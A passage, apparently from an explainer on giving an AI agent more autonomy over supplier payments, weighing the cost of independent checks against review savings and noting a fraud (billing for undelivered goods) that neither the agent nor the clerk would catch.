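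The figure of 299 comes from the break-even calculation in the sixth section. For payments of up to $500, the same calculation gives a lower acceptable failure rate of 0.4%, which takes about 750 clean checks to show. Some of those checks must cover payments between $200 and $500.

The promotion may not be worth the cost. If an independent check costs $10, 299 of them cost about $3,000. Letting the agent make 25 small payments alone saves $50 a week in reviews, so the company would need 60 weeks to recover that cost. Suppliers' monthly statements could make checking cheaper, because each one confirms many payments at once. Without a cheaper check like this, the company could reasonably leave the agent at the third stage, with the clerk approving every payment.

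The redesign would still miss a fraud in which every detail matches. A genuine supplier, paid into its usual account, could bill for a real order that it never delivered. The agent and the clerk would both see an invoice that looked valid, so the company would also need someone in the warehouse to confirm that the goods arrived.
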